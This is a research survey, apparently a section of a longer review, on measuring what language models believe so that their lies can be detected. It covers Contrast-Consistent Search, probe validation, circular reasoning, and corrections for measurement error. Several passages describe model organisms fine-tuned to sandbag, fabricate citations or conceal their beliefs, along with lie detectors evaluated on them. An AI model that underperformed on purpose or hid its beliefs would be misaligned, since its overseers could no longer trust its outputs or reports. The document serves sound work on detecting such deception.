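Another approach is to ask a question in several ways and treat the stable answer as the model's belief. MASK does this with neutral prompts, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses a version called the "default belief", which relies on the ordinary assistant persona. Smith and colleagues accept that questioning is often enough in a neutral context, provided the answers stay the same when the questions are rephrased. The approach fails in the case that matters most for lie detection, when a model keeps up a lie, because its answers will also be consistent.

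Inconsistency is also ambiguous, because it may come from how researchers extract the answer. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They took probabilities both from the model's next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from numbers it wrote out. Over 480 pairs of questions, the sum of the two answers' probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 with the next-token method and 0.122 with the written numbers. With the next-token method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

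The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Totals averaged 0.264 too low for next-token probabilities and 0.054 too high for written ones. The model and the questions were the same, so incoherent beliefs alone cannot explain the difference, and at least one method adds an error of its own.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Perhaps consistency can be used to find a good proxy as well as to expose a bad one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to try to locate a model's knowledge from logical consistency alone. They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They averaged the activations for all texts with the same ending and subtracted that average from each text's activations, so that the probe would not simply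 detect the last word.

They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true. With *p⁺* for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* for the "No" text, training minimises

*L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²*

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from meeting that condition by giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and the pair 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

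CCS gave encouraging early results, answering 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two possible answers, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried putting other questions with wrong answers before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe's accuracy hardly changed when the model's output did, as one would hope if the probe measured belief.

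The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so the score could never fall below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose the assignment without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though neither probability depends on the correct answer to the question.

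The proof shows that such a probe would have the lowest possible loss, not that training would find it. A linear probe might be unable to compute the number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with properties that a model does represent. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two simpler methods dropped to chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

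Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while the two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when Alice's opinion was stated explicitly, the probe may instead have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

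Their broader argument holds without Alice, because a model that predicts internet text well would benefit from representing what many different people and groups believe. Those beliefs are also roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not separate them from the model's own beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. For a statement *x* and any property *P*, the probability that *x* is true and has *P*, plus the probability that *x* is false or lacks *P*, is always 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency test as well as "true" does. When they trained CCS on simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the loss was low but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probes' average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probes had mostly detected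 negation, which the subtraction step was supposed to hide. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

CCS would also misstate how confident a model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards the extremes even if the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best identify yes-or-no beliefs.

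### Implanted and "belief-verified" beliefs

Researchers can also try to create the belief themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they write documents that treat a false claim as true and train the model on them. If the model accepts the claim, researchers would have a known false belief to test against, which ordinary test items don't provide. Smith and colleagues object that someone still has to check whether the training worked, using the same methods as for any other belief. They cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that such training did not always implant the claim and was less successful when the claim was implausible.

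Cooney and colleagues found the same gap in seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known flaw. None came with strong enough evidence of belief to be used for testing lie detectors. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). In another family, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. The hints are better evidence of belief, but the model might have learned patterns among them without representing the word.

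They tried to do better with their own "belief-verified" models. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote instructions, generated about 2,000 questions, and recorded how a reasoning model answered while following the instructions. A second model, GPT-5.5, made small corrections. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned the original model on the transcripts. This produced 13 models covering seven behaviours, such as fabricating citations or doing badly at mathematics questions in English.

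To verify the implanted beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They also tested the gender and mathematics models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. By comparison, an earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

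These are among the best belief labels available, because a learned denial would not by itself produce feminine adjectives in a translation. But the new tasks tested only three of the seven behaviours, so the labels for the other four rely on the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues describe the verification as probabilistic evidence and accept that some labels may be wrong.

They then compared lie detectors on these models and on Varied Deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements correctly identified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

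| Detector | Instructed lies | Belief-verified models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive completions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Wrong labels could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. A perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of labelled lies that really are lies. A result of 0.52 would require *t* to be 0.04, meaning that 96% of the lie labels were wrong, and the translation and mathematics results make that hard to believe. Part of the drop is due to the cut-off. The first probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest statements fairly often, even though its classifications were close to chance.

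A judge model that could read the chain of thought reached 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this result to their procedure, which kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief and then let the judge read that reasoning.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how much such choices matter. It tests new probes on the same seven behaviours and counts an answer as a lie if a chain-of-thought monitor flags it. One probe's AUROC was about 0.17 higher than the "did you lie?" probe's on one group of models and 0.12 higher on the gender models, but 0.04 lower on the mathematics model. The honest examples also differ. Cooney and colleagues used control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, while *Telling FIBS* uses a model's truthful denials of goals that belong to the other models. The paper also leaves out the models built on Qwen 3.5. Some of the improvement may therefore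 come from the labels and not from the probe.

### Five workarounds

Chain-of-thought labels and implanted beliefs are two of five workarounds that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider for their labelling problems.

| Workaround | Its attraction | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model knows are false, whether or not it means to deceive | Such statements are easier to produce, and deceivers must be able to make them | Promising, but all three problems return in a similar form |
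| Take labels from the chain of thought | A written intention to deceive is usually unambiguous | Useful but incomplete, and risky in the long term |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | The researcher chooses the belief | Useful for research, but someone must still show that the model holds it |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Fewer conceptual problems, but labels are as hard to assign or harder |
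| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | It may turn out to be true | Possible, but nobody can test it at present |

They judge the workarounds valuable but insufficient alone. They are pessimistic about the examples researchers have now, but expect deception to be identifiable in principle. The first workaround looks the most useful for studying belief because it removes the need to establish an intention. For many plain facts, researchers can gather good evidence of what a model accepts by questioning it in varied neutral settings. This is harder when the setting itself may have changed the answer.

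### The circular argument

The reasoning behind a typical probe validation has four steps:

1. A probe measures belief if its results match the model's beliefs.
2. Nobody can observe the beliefs, so researchers compare the results with substitute labels.
3. The substitute labels match the beliefs.
4. The results match the labels, so they match the beliefs.

Researchers measure how well the results match the labels, but they usually assume that the labels match the beliefs. The labels can still be useful if this assumption is only approximately true. Suppose the labels match belief on a share *q* of yes-or-no items and the probe matches the labels on a share *a*. If both shares are above one half, the probe matches belief on between *a* + *q* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *q*| of the items. With *a* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.90, that is between 88% and 92%. A researcher who could estimate *q* could therefore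 bound how often the probe matches belief, although a probe with high average agreement could still fail on every false belief.

The argument becomes circular when the evidence for *q* comes from the probe, or from something that relies on the same assumption. Suppose a probe trained on truth labels classifies "The Sun orbits the Earth" as false, but the model asserts it. Researchers conclude that the model is lying, collect many such cases, and use them as labelled lies to test a second probe. If the second probe agrees with these labels, this adds no evidence about belief, because the researchers assumed that the first probe measured belief when they created the labels.

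Cooney and colleagues face a milder form of the problem. Verifying a lie is itself lie detection, so they can only test detectors on lies that some method already detects. Lies that no current method can verify are left out, and these may be harder to catch. They also suspect that making a belief detectable by one method could make it easier for other methods to detect.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will help auditors find misbehaviour, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". For the weak hope, researchers only need a signal that correlates with misbehaviour, and they can check the misbehaviour itself. The strong hope involves claims about belief, so it needs the third step of the argument.

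Chen and colleagues limited circularity by separating roles. Human annotators decided which edits to a text should change a judge's verdict, and three unrelated model families generated, verified and judged the texts. For the belief-verified models, GPT-5.5 corrected the training transcripts and GPT-5.5 Pro was the judge, so one family filled two roles. This may not have affected the result, but a judge from another family would have removed the doubt.

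### When agreement misleads

Researchers often try to avoid circular validation by showing that two proxies agree. Suppose two proxies for a yes-or-no belief are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the proxies agree 68% of the time. If they make identical errors, they always agree. Each proxy is 80% accurate in both cases, but the pair that always agrees provides less evidence because the second proxy adds no information to the first.

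More generally, if both proxies are wrong together on a share *j* of the items, they agree on 0.6 + 2*j*. As *j* rises from 0 to 0.2, agreement rises from 60% to 100% while accuracy stays the same. Agreement also cannot distinguish good proxies from bad ones without further assumptions, since two independent proxies would agree on 68% of items whether each was right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. Shared errors also cause problems in regressions, which is why researchers use instrumental variables.

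*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which the true outcome was available. ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Pita attributes the agreement to both treating negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This single study concerned prediction rather than belief, but it shows that people and models can make the same error.

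Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern among probes. They compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using logic. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The "Banana" experiment suggests that both tend to find whatever feature is most prominent, so their agreement may not mean that they reached the model's knowledge by two different routes.

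### Checks that can fail

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that other sciences began in the same position. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) gives the example of thermometers. To test whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, we need to know the temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the general point that we cannot settle what a quantity is independently of what counts as measuring it.

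Scientists made progress without first escaping this circle. They trusted early instruments because the readings roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold. They then used the instruments to correct those sensations, for example when lukewarm water felt warm only because the hand had been in cold water. Fixed points such as the boiling point of water made numerical scales possible. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on the previous one and may also correct it.

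Regnault's test was valuable because mercury could fail it, and did, without anyone knowing the true temperature. By the same standard, some checks on belief proxies are weaker than others. A low CCS loss is weak evidence because a probe for any yes-or-no property could achieve it. A chain-of-thought judge has little chance to fail when it is tested on responses that researchers selected for their revealing reasoning. Agreement between two probes trained on the same truth labels is also weak evidence, because both will tend to reproduce any errors in the labels.

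| Check | What would count as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a statement and its negation | The probabilities do not add up to 1 | Qwen3.8-27B failed often, especially with next-token probabilities |
| Add an irrelevant word to the text | The probe tracks the added word | CCS and two simpler methods failed |
| Give a model new tasks that depend on an implanted belief | The model does not act on the belief | Belief-verified models acted on it in 60% to 94% of cases |
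| Give one of two equal players in a game of deception a lie detector | That player wins no more than half the games | Proposed by Smith and colleagues |
| Describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones | The reading for "the ball drawn is purple" is far from 0.4 | Proposed by Levinstein and Herrmann |

Researchers do not need to label individual lies in the game, because a useful detector should help the player using it win more often. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector could succeed by recognising who has a reason to lie, so researchers would need to vary the game.

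The urn is the closest thing here to a fixed point like boiling water, because it gives researchers a degree of belief to expect, assuming the model accepts the description and can do the arithmetic. It also permits a test that Regnault's comparison did not include. A belief probe should stay near 0.4 when a researcher rewords the description of the urn, and move to about 0.6 when the researcher swaps the numbers of yellow and purple balls. Agreement between probes can't show that they respond to such changes, since thermometers stuck at the same reading would also agree perfectly. Chen and colleagues make the same point about AI judges. They require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant facts alone and to change it when an edit alters them. The judges they tested kept their verdicts 94.5% of the time under irrelevant edits but changed them only 31.9% of the time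 under relevant ones.

Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath and be confident that they were measuring the same temperature. Proxies for a model's belief are harder to compare because the belief may change with the prompt, as Gemini's belief about its identity seems to have done. Two proxies that disagree across prompts could therefore both be right. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers need to take both readings in the same context, for example by scoring the activations from the response in which the model states its confidence.

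## Random error, attenuation and errors-in-variables corrections

Random error in a belief proxy makes relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose a model acts consistently on its beliefs, and a researcher compares a probe's scores with the model's actions over many statements. If the scores are noisy, they will seem only weakly related to the actions, and the researcher may conclude that the model rarely uses its beliefs. Errors-in-variables corrections try to undo this effect, but they require an estimate of how noisy the proxy is, and most work only for a particular kind of noise.

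### How random error weakens a relationship

If a proxy has no systematic error, each reading is the belief plus random error:

*X = B + E*

*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) gives the conditions for classical measurement error. The errors must average zero, have the same variance at every level of belief, and be unrelated across readings. They must also be independent of the belief, the outcome and the other variables in the analysis.

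Let *Y* be an outcome that depends on the belief, such as how strongly a model recommends an action that makes sense only if the proposition is true:

*Y = a + βB + e*

A researcher who has *X* instead of *B* estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of *X* and *Y* by the variance of *X*. Random error leaves the covariance unchanged because it is unrelated to *Y*, but it adds to the variance:

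*slope = β Var(B) / [Var(B) + Var(E)] = βλ*

The factor *λ* is the proxy's reliability. If it is 0.7, a true slope of 0.5 appears as 0.35. Testing more statements won't correct this, because the estimate will converge on 0.35.

When both variables are noisy, their correlation shrinks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)*

If two attributes have a true correlation of 0.8 and their proxies have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. The proxies then share only 27% of their variance, although the attributes share 64% (0.8²). *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that a proxy with a reliability of 0.40 could not correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfect measure.

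Attenuation matters for studies that treat a weak relationship as a finding. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* estimates how well each of a model's beliefs holds up when a probe reads it alongside other propositions that the model doesn't reject. The belief's probability explained a median of only 39% to 47% of the variance in this stability score, depending on the subject, and the paper concludes that stability contains information beyond the probability. Random error could produce a similar result. If both scores had reliabilities of 0.7 and independent errors, even a perfect underlying linear relationship would explain only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the variance.

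In the paper, the variation in stability that probability did not explain was positively correlated in 99.0% of model pairs, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. Independent noise would not produce this pattern, but the researchers accept that the models may share measurement factors, since they all saw the same propositions and the same type of probe.

The effect of random error also depends on which variable contains it. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) show in *mecor* that random error in the outcome leaves the slope unbiased. A noisy probe gives too small a slope when researchers use its scores to predict a model's actions, but not when the scores are the outcome, such as in a test of whether a prompt changes a belief. An error of scale biases that test. If the probe's scores overstate every difference in belief by 50%, the estimated effect of the prompt will also be 50% too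 large.

Sometimes the researcher assigns a value and the belief varies around it. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, call this Berkson error and give the example of assigning workers an asbestos exposure based on their years at a site. Similarly, a model told that four of the ten balls in an urn are purple may believe the probability of drawing purple is 0.37 or 0.44 instead of 0.4. If these deviations are unrelated to the assigned values, a regression on the assigned values gives the correct slope, and dividing it by a reliability would make it too large.

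Random error can also hide the shape of a relationship. Keogh and White report that it makes curved relationships look straighter. Suppose a model acts exactly when its belief exceeds 0.5, its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model will then act on about 16% of statements with a proxy reading of 0.4, because its belief in those statements is above 0.5. A plot of actions against readings will therefore rise gradually, even though the model has a sharp threshold.

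When several predictors are noisy, the bias can go in either direction, so error in a control variable can create a spurious effect or hide a real one.

### Yes-or-no proxies

A yes-or-no proxy cannot have classical error. If 1 means that the model believes a statement, a mistake about a believed statement can only lower the reading, and a mistake about any other statement can only raise it. Two numbers describe the errors instead. Sensitivity is the share of believed statements that the proxy labels "believed", and specificity is the share of the remaining statements that it labels "not believed". If the true share of believed statements is *p*, the observed share is

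*p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)*

Suppose a proxy has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model believes 50% of one set of statements and 30% of another. The proxy labels 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 55% of the first set and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 41% of the second as believed. It multiplies every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so the true difference of 20 points appears as 14.

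Researchers can reverse the calculation by subtracting 0.2 from each observed share and dividing by 0.7. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces the general version, the matrix method, to a 1977 paper by Barron. The correction can also reveal wrong error rates. If the proxy labelled only 15% of statements "believed", the corrected share would be −7%, and unless sampling error explained the negative value, at least one of the two error rates would have to be wrong for those statements.

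The 14-point result assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose a model believes half the statements under both an honest prompt and a prompt to lie, but the proxy's sensitivity is 0.9 under the honest prompt and 0.7 under the prompt to lie. With a specificity of 0.8 under both, the observed shares are 55% and 45%, a 10-point difference even though the model's beliefs are equally common in both conditions. Statisticians call such error "differential" because it changes with another variable in the comparison, in this case the prompt.

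Error that is the same in both groups can still inflate a relationship. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of people who report their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire, where errors in the two answers may be correlated. Asking a model for its belief and its planned action in the same prompt carries the same risk. The paper also warns that with more than two categories, error can bias individual comparisons in either direction, which applies to probes that classify statements as true, false or neither.

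Turning a continuous probe score into a yes-or-no label can produce differential error even when the error in the original score is classical, as Keogh and White explain. The mislabelled statements are mostly ones where the model's belief is close to the cut-off. A belief of 0.55 is more likely to be mislabelled than one of 0.95, and the model is also less likely to act on it, so the labelling errors are related to the outcome, which is whether the model acts. Analysing the continuous score avoids this problem.

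### What counts as a repeated measurement

The correction formulas require an estimate of reliability, which researchers usually get from repeated measurements. Repeating a probe exactly gives the same score, so they have to change something between readings, and what they change determines which source of error they measure.

| What changes | Which error the repeats reveal | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
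| Nothing | None | Reliability is 1 by construction |
| The sample of statements used to train the probe | Error from the choice of training sample | Errors that every sample produces look like belief |
| The wording of the statement | Sensitivity to wording | A paraphrase may change the meaning |
| The token or layer that the probe reads | Error specific to one location | The locations may hold different information |
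| The surrounding prompt | Sensitivity to context | The prompt may change the belief |
| The random choice of tokens in a sampled answer | Sampling error in an elicited report | The setting that removes this error may be unlike ordinary use |

Suppose the variance of belief across statements is 1, the wording of each statement adds 0.25, and the choice of training sample adds 0.15. If researchers retrain the probe on a new sample but keep the wording, the wording error repeats and is counted as belief, so reliability appears to be 1.25/1.40, or 0.89. If they paraphrase each statement but keep the probe, reliability appears to be 1.15/1.40, or 0.82. They have to change both to get the correct reliability, which is 1/1.40, or 0.71. Correcting a slope with 0.89 instead would recover only 80% of its true value.

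Psychologists distinguish a test's stability over time, agreement between equivalent versions of it, and agreement among its items. *From Prompts to Constructs* finds that elicited reports are nearly perfectly stable over time when the software always picks the most likely token, but warns that this setting may be the least representative of normal use. Agreement between versions can be much worse. The review cites research in which altering details such as option labels could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. By comparison, a well-established personality questionnaire for people has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

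Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises that researchers who use a model only to classify text may not need all three kinds of reliability, but those who attribute a psychological pattern to the model do. Claims about a model's beliefs attribute such a pattern, so they need all three. Even high reliability would not be enough to validate a proxy for belief, because a model that tends to agree with everything also answers consistently.

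Probe readings from two locations in the activations may not be repeated measurements of the same quantity. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights based on a user's earlier choices. Their probes could decode the model's estimate of the user's preferences at all three token positions tested. They could not decode its choice of flight at the earliest position, because the model had not yet processed the new options. Treating the three positions as repeated measurements of the choice would mistake this difference for noise.

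### Retraining and reprompting in P-StaT

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how easily truth judgments change. Their framework, P-StaT, covers 16 open models and statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with other material also labelled as true. They counted how many true statements the retrained probe no longer labelled as true.

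The added statements either used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", or came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Random vectors served as a control. In a separate test without probes, each prompt gave the model 100 of the invented or fictional statements and then asked whether the real statement was true, false or neither.

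| Subject | Probe, invented names | Probe, fiction | Probe, random vectors | Prompt, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% |
| Medical treatments | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% |

The percentages are shares of all the true test statements, pooled across models. No single reliability figure could summarise them, because judgments about cities hardly changed when the researchers retrained the probe but changed more than any others when the researchers altered the prompt. The prompted answers involved no random sampling, so repeating a prompt exactly would have given the same answer every time.

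Dies and colleagues point out that the order of the subjects under prompting depends partly on how many statements a model initially accepted, because a model can only withdraw a judgment it has made. Their counts imply that models withdrew 59% of their initial "true" judgments for cities, 66% for medical treatments and 53% for word definitions.

Most of these changes are systematic. If two readings differed only by random error, about as many statements should gain the label "true" as lose it. When the researchers retrained the probe with invented words, 3,233 word definitions lost the label and only 785 gained it, because changing the training labels had moved the boundary of "true" in one direction. With fictional words, 408 lost it and 479 gained it, which is much closer to what random error would produce.

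The prompted results have the same imbalance. For cities, 3,629 statements lost the label and 567 gained it. The added text may have changed what the models believed, how they interpreted the question or how they answered. A researcher who calculated reliability from these answers would count all such changes as random error and get too low a figure.

### Correcting a correlation

Charles Spearman's correction reverses the attenuation formula:

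*corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁r₂)*

In the earlier example, dividing the observed correlation, 0.52, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √0.42, recovers 0.80. Researchers often estimate each reliability by splitting the measurements into two halves and correlating them. Each half is noisier than the full set, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), to convert the correlation between halves, *r*, into a reliability for the full set.

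*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to the correlation between an information-based score and the success of a model judge. On the paper's peer-review task, the information-based score had a reliability of about 0.66. A version of the correction that apparently leaves out the Spearman–Brown step gave values above 1 in 42% of resamples, although no true correlation can exceed 1. Leaving out that step raises the result by about 15%, because it means dividing by the square root of the reliability of each half (about 0.50) instead of that of the full set (0.66).

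Understating a reliability always overcorrects, but the result doesn't always look wrong. Here is what the correction does to the correlation of 0.52 when the researcher uses values other than the real reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

| Reliabilities used | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.16 |

The last value is impossible, so a researcher would notice the problem. The value of 0.95 is more likely to mislead because it looks like evidence that two proxies measure almost the same thing. Reporting the uncorrected correlation and a range of plausible reliabilities lets readers judge how much of the result comes from the correction.

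A reliability estimated in one study may not hold in another, even for the same proxy, because reliability depends on how much the beliefs vary as well as on the error. If the error variance is 0.02 and the belief variance is 0.06, reliability is 0.75. On a set of statements that the model believes to more similar degrees, the belief variance might be only 0.02, and reliability would fall to 0.50. If the error variance is the same in both studies, researchers can use it to calculate the new study's reliability.

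### Regression calibration

Regression calibration corrects a slope by replacing each reading with the best estimate of the true value. Keogh and White describe how to do this with two readings of the same quantity:

1. Obtain a second reading for at least some of the items.
2. Regress the second reading on the first, including the other variables from the main analysis.
3. Use the coefficient of the first reading as *λ*.
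4. Divide the uncorrected slope by *λ*, or repeat the main analysis with the predicted values in place of the readings.
5. Include the uncertainty in *λ* when calculating the margin of error, for example by resampling the data.

The second reading can be used in place of the unknown belief because its error averages zero and is unrelated to the first reading. Suppose a probe's readings average 0.50 and *λ* is 0.7. The prediction for a statement with a reading of 0.90 is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.78. It is lower than the reading because an unusually high reading probably contains some positive error.

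Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, report that in pregnant women, a 10 mmHg rise in a single blood-pressure reading was associated with a 1.18 µmol/L rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings per woman showed that a single reading had a reliability of about 0.6. Correcting for this measurement error increased the estimated rise in creatinine to 2.04 µmol/L, but also widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

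Corrected estimates normally have wider intervals, because a correction removes bias without adding information about the beliefs. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out that such methods cannot recover each individual's true value. Researchers could therefore correct their estimate of how strongly belief affects action and still not know whether the model believes that the Sun orbits the Earth.

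Dividing by *λ* is exact only for linear relationships. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a model repeats a false claim, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, and the correction becomes an approximation. Keogh and White report that it works well in many such cases. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), the uncorrected analysis recovered only 81% to 88% of an effect. The researchers found that dividing by the reliability worked for their main analysis, but they warn that it may overcorrect when the outcome is more strongly non-linear.

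### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of error by adding more of it. Nab and Groenwold describe the usual procedure:

1. Estimate the variance of the error in the readings.
2. Add simulated error with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance.
3. Repeat the analysis about 100 times at each level and average the slopes.
4. Fit a curve to the averages and extend it back to the point where there would be no error.

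Suppose the true slope is 1, the variance of belief is 1 and the error variance is 0.5. Without simulation noise, the slopes are as follows.

| Total error, as a multiple of the original | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

A straight line through these points gives a slope of 0.78 at zero error, and a quadratic gives 0.90. Both miss the true slope of 1 because the slope follows neither shape as the error decreases. The researcher can observe the slope only when the error is at least as large as in the original data, and has to guess the rest of the curve.

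Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in a large set of simulations. They varied the reliability of the measure from 0.05 to 0.91 and gave both regression calibration and SIMEX correct information about the error variance. Regression calibration had a median bias of 0.8%, compared with −19.0% for SIMEX. The median coverage of SIMEX's 95% confidence intervals was only 85%. SIMEX estimates were slightly less variable. In the blood-pressure example, SIMEX moved the slope from 1.18 to 1.67 instead of 2.04.

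SIMEX has the advantage of flexibility. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* explains that researchers can extend it to any error they can simulate and keep using their existing software for the main analysis. SIMEX could therefore suit a complicated analysis of probe scores for which nobody has worked out a correction formula. For an ordinary linear or logistic regression, the simulations favour regression calibration.

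### Methods that need the true value

Researchers can correct systematic error as well as random error if they know the true value for some of the items. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one way to do this. Suppose a probe classifies 62% of 10,000 statements as believed. In a random sample of 200 statements for which the model's beliefs are known, the probe classifies 60% as believed, but the model actually believes 52%. The method subtracts this 8-point difference from 62% and estimates that the model believes 54% of all the statements. The correction works whatever the cause of the probe's errors, provided the sample is random and its labels are correct.

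Nobody has such a sample for belief. Labels of factual truth cannot replace it, because the method corrects the estimate towards whatever the labels measure. With truth labels, it would estimate what share of the 10,000 statements is true, however good or bad the probe was.

Nab and colleagues distinguish four kinds of study that can supply the information for a correction.

| Study | What it needs | Equivalent for belief |
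|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The true value for a random part of the main sample | None, since nobody can observe the belief |
| Replicates | Repeated readings with independent random errors | Paraphrases or retrained probes, if their errors really are independent |
| Calibration | A second measure with only random error | No proxy is known to have this property |
| External validation | The true value in a separate dataset | Urns and implanted beliefs come closest |

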